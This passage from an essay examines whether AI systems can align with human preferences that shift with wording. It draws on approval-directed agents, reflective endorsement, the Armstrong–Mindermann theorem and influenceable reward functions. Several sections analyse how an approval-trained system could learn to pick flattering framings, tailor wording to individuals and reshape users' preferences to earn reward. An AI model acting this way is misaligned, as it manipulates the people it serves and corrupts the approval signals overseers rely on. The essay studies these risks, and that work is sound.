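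Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point may matter. Different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He suggests that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stands out. If none does, he would be content with any that made "a Nice Place to Live". That may be sensible, but it gives up the idea that there is one thing people would want.

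### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more modest proposal. The system estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer has to judge only the next step, not the whole future of the world. Christiano also expected errors to do less damage than in a system that pursues a fixed goal, because an overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a careless assistant but not one that worked against her.

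Christiano expected the overseer to become wiser and better informed as the system improved, but he wrote that the overseer's values would stay the same. The evidence on framing gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because an overseer can only rate an action under some description, and the choice of description can affect the rating.

Suppose a system takes the 72 and 22 percent who chose the certain programme in the disease problem as an overseer's expected ratings under the two wordings. It averages them, giving weight w to the wording about lives saved. The certain programme's rating is then

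0.72w + 0.22(1 − w) = 0.22 + 0.50w

The safe programme's share is above one half only if w is more than 0.56. With equal weights, the risky programme wins by 53 to 47. The ratings don't show which weights are right, so whoever sets the weights chooses the programme. Reflecting for longer may not help much either. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect were as sensitive to the wording as those who weren't told to, though they reflected only briefly.

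Christiano has a good reply to part of this problem, because choosing a wording is also an action. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later post revisiting the idea, describes the original intuition that such systems wouldn't lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors wouldn't want them to. The hospital head would presumably also object to a system that picked whichever wording won her over, so a system that checked each message against her likely approval would avoid doing so. But it would still have to choose some wording. She might well approve of seeing both descriptions together, but a combined description can act as a third frame.

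Christiano wrote in another post, *In defense of maximization*, that he would feel more comfortable with approval-directed systems that didn't use their ingenuity to find ways of exploiting their users. He thought there was room for improvement here, but didn't see the concern as a reason to abandon the approach.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Endorsement on reflection also appears in the instructions companies write for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if it is the kind they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also offers a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

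The disclosure test works well against deliberate framing. A system that quotes survival rates because the hospital head refuses when it quotes death rates could hardly tell her that reason, so it would fail the test. But a system that quotes survival rates by default could readily disclose this and pass, even though the default would still determine her answer.

Endorsement works best as a standard when a person's answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Most people who want code written for them would probably say so under any wording. A hospital head might be less consistent about relying on an AI system to plan surgery. She could endorse the arrangement when told it "frees her to see patients" and object to it when told she "no longer makes the plans".

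OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more weight on autonomy, which the company aims to maximise as far as is safe and feasible. In the announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company encourages its models to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. Like Sugden's proposal to value people's opportunities, this approach doesn't require users to have settled preferences. But a model with no agenda still has to choose how to frame an outcome, for example by writing either that 200 of 600 people will be saved or that 400 will die.

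### Choosing among idealised selves

A common view in philosophy is that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been drawn to this view but doubts that it can provide a single authoritative standard.

His doubts begin with the fact that people's wishes, habits and intuitions often conflict. If a person had only one goal, an idealised version of her would just be better at pursuing it. Idealising a real person means resolving these conflicts, so the process helps to determine her values as well as revealing them. The resulting values then depend greatly on which process is used.

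A proposal that aims at what a person would endorse on reflection has to specify the process of reflection. One option is to give her all the facts, whether or not she currently favours that process. But she might end up with different values if she learned the same facts in a different order, and the facts alone don't determine how much weight she should give each of two conflicting wishes. Another option is to use whatever process she currently favours, but she may be torn between processes or wrong about which is best, and some people would favour one that made them stop considering alternatives early. The remaining option is to use the process she would favour once idealised. This is circular, and far too many processes would pass, including brainwashing thorough enough to convince her that it had improved her understanding.

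Two idealised versions of the hospital head could know all the same things and still disagree because they learned them in a different order. One read letters from patients before the statistics and now opposes the newer operation. The other read the statistics first and supports it. Each thinks she came to the evidence in the right order, so they would give different answers if asked which of them is the real ideal.

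Carlsmith sees several possible responses to this problem. The different versions of the hospital head might agree, although nobody knows whether they would. Or they might agree on enough to rule out some options without selecting the best one, as a partial ranking can. If none of them would send the patients home untreated, for example, the real hospital head has good reason not to do so. Where they disagree, she can treat them as advisers and choose whom to follow. Carlsmith thinks of this choice as creating a value more than discovering one, but he admits that he hasn't fully worked out how it could be neither an attempt to meet some further standard nor an arbitrary pick.

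This leaves the hospital head with a choice to make, but it is much less useful to a system acting for her. If the system chooses the adviser, it supplies the part of her values that was missing. It could ask her to choose instead, but it would have to describe the two advisers, and her decision might depend on how it described them.

### Preferences and errors that fit the same choices

An AI system might hope to avoid these questions by watching people closely enough to learn what they really want. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They described a person's behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes any mistakes she tends to make:

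behaviour = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the behaviour. At least four combinations fit the hospital head's conflicting answers about the newer operation:

| What she wants | How she turns it into a choice |
|---|---|
| The newer operation | Correctly, except that talk of deaths frightens her |
| No newer operation | Correctly, except that talk of survival lulls her |
| To say yes to cheerful descriptions and no to grim ones | Correctly every time |
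| Nothing in particular | By following the wording |

Each combination predicts exactly the same answers, so more answers of this kind wouldn't help distinguish between them. The problem is general because, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, even if only by ignoring the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. Some absurd combinations of goals and rationality are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. These include a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what she does and a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite. A realistic account, with human goals and human biases, is likely to be more complicated than either. The observer therefore has to add an assumption about which behaviour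 counts as a mistake, as Goldin and Reck do when they assume that people who choose consistently are choosing what they prefer.

The theorem is consistent with the hospital head having a preference, because the first row of the table could be true. People make such assumptions all the time and mostly get by. For example, nobody supposes that a friend who orders soup is trying to avoid it. Common sense is less helpful in choosing between the first two rows, because either fear or false comfort could be distorting her judgment. Her own account of which it was would help only if the observer assumed that she could tell.

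### When the system chooses the wording

Researchers who study framing usually assign the wording at random, but training an AI system to win approval gives it an incentive to choose the wording people are most likely to approve. If a system earned a point each time an official approved the certain programme in the disease problem, and officials responded as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, it would earn more points by describing the outcomes as lives saved than as deaths.

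| How the system chooses the wording | Officials who approve | People who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Always describes deaths | 22% | 200 |
| Tosses a coin | 47% | 200 |
| Always describes lives saved | 72% | 200 |

A system that began by tossing a coin would soon learn by trial and error to stop mentioning deaths. Switching from the first policy to the last gains it 50 percentage points of approval, and not one more person survives. Nobody needs to have intended this, since the system only has to repeat what has earned points before. If it earned points for approval of the risky programme instead, it would learn to describe deaths and would get 78 percent. It can therefore get a large majority for either programme, so a large majority is no evidence about which programme people would endorse. (With the average gap in the later experiments that Kühberger pooled, the gain would be 22 points,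 not 50.)

A system that knew its users could raise approval further. Suppose 10 percent of officials respond to the framing in the opposite way to most, and approve the certain programme only when its outcomes are described as deaths. If the system identified them, it could show each official the more effective wording and raise approval from 72 to 82 percent.

The system's success would also hide the framing effect. An experiment reveals the effect by comparing two groups given different wordings, but a system that always describes lives saved produces no second group. Its records would show only that 72 percent of officials approved, and a reward model trained on them would score the certain programme 0.94 points above the risky one. If the system had always described deaths, the model would have scored the certain programme 1.27 points below. If the system later asked related questions,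 people could make the preference look firmer by trying to stay consistent with their first answers.

Experiments show that AI systems can shift what people say they think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. They tested 19 models on 707 issues. Typical conversations moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive set-up moved it by about 16. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. One method the researchers used to make models more persuasive was training a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people, then using it to select replies. Developers do something similar in RLHF.

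The models in these conversations were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, so many people may have changed their minds because they had learned something, or thought they had, and not just because of the wording. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. The experiment is good evidence that a system can change people's stated views when it tries to, but weak evidence of how much it could change them just by choosing among equivalent descriptions. It also doesn't show which view people would endorse after checking the facts.

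### Judging a change from before and after

If an AI system can change what people want, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the old preferences or the new ones. Micah Carroll and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions can alter, rather than as fixed.

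Suppose the hospital head cares mainly about safety. The system could leave her alone and keep the older operation, or it could send her a year of messages about waiting lists, after which she would care mainly about speed and welcome the newer one. Her two sets of preferences might score these plans as follows:

| Plan | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and keep the older operation | 6 | 3 |
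| Send the messages and switch to the newer one | 4 | 9 |

She now prefers to be left alone, but her later preferences favour the messages. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that, on this analysis, existing training methods implicitly favour one set of preferences over the other. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's early preferences, while RLHF favours the judgments she makes after the interaction. A system trained with RLHF could therefore gain by changing her preferences before asking for her judgment.

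Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which the system may adopt a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. The messages fail this test because under her present preferences they score 4 and leaving her alone scores 6. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes and would often be the safest recommendation. A system that followed the rule might rarely help anyone whose preferences could change. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean when the hospital head has asked about the operation. The system has to describe the operation in some way to answer her, and if it stays silent, her patients keep waiting.

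### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those norms. The hospital's system would then follow the norms of a good medical adviser. It would give both the survival rate and the death rate, explain what they leave out, and not push her towards either answer. It could do this without knowing how she ranks the operations, or whether she ranks them at all.

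The strongest objection is that people still have to decide what the norms are. If their approval of a norm depends on its framing, as it may have for the students in Ohio and Bonn, then norms are an unstable target too.

Framing probably affects people's support for some norms much less than it affects their judgments about the cases those norms cover. It is hard to think of a fair description that would persuade most people to accept an adviser who picks his words to get a signature. But a norm that nearly everyone accepts may give little guidance in a particular case. Advisers can agree that they should describe an operation honestly and still disagree about which figure to put first.

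### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to set limits on that change. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time in response to what the system does and how it presents options and asks questions. In the disease problem, the programme would be what the system does, and the wording would be how it presents the options. They say that designers and institutions determine the presentation. This describes a form with fixed boxes reasonably well, but it fits a chatbot less well because the chatbot writes its own sentences.

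One proposal places five constraints on an AI system. The system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse what happened when she looks back. There should be limits on how far and how fast the system shifts her preferences. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

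The second of these is a form of reflective endorsement, but Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person ends up with. A system that sent the hospital head a year of messages about waiting lists would pass, since by then she would be glad of the newer operation. The rule about beliefs wouldn't prohibit this if all the messages were true, and it wouldn't prohibit choosing between two accurate descriptions of one programme. Preventing such cases therefore depends largely on the limit on influence.

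To apply that limit, the system compares the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline:

influence = distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline)

Suppose a designer allows the share of officials who approve the programme with the certain outcome to shift by at most 25 percentage points from a baseline. One possible baseline is the share who approve it when the description mentions both lives saved and deaths. In Druckman's experiment, people given such a description split about evenly between the two programmes.

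| Baseline | Shift when the system describes lives saved | Shift when it describes deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about lives saved | 0 points | 50 points |
| Wording about deaths | 50 points | 0 points |
| Wording about both | 22 points | 28 points |

The system may describe lives saved only under the first and third baselines, and deaths only under the second. Someone must therefore choose a baseline before the limit can determine which description the system may use.

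Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of the limits for others to decide, and write that alignment is "underdetermined" until someone decides which changes in preference count as improvements. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some systems, and what a human tutor would have done as the baseline for an AI tutor. For the hospital's system, the natural comparison would be a good doctor, but doctors also have to choose between quoting the survival rate and the death rate.
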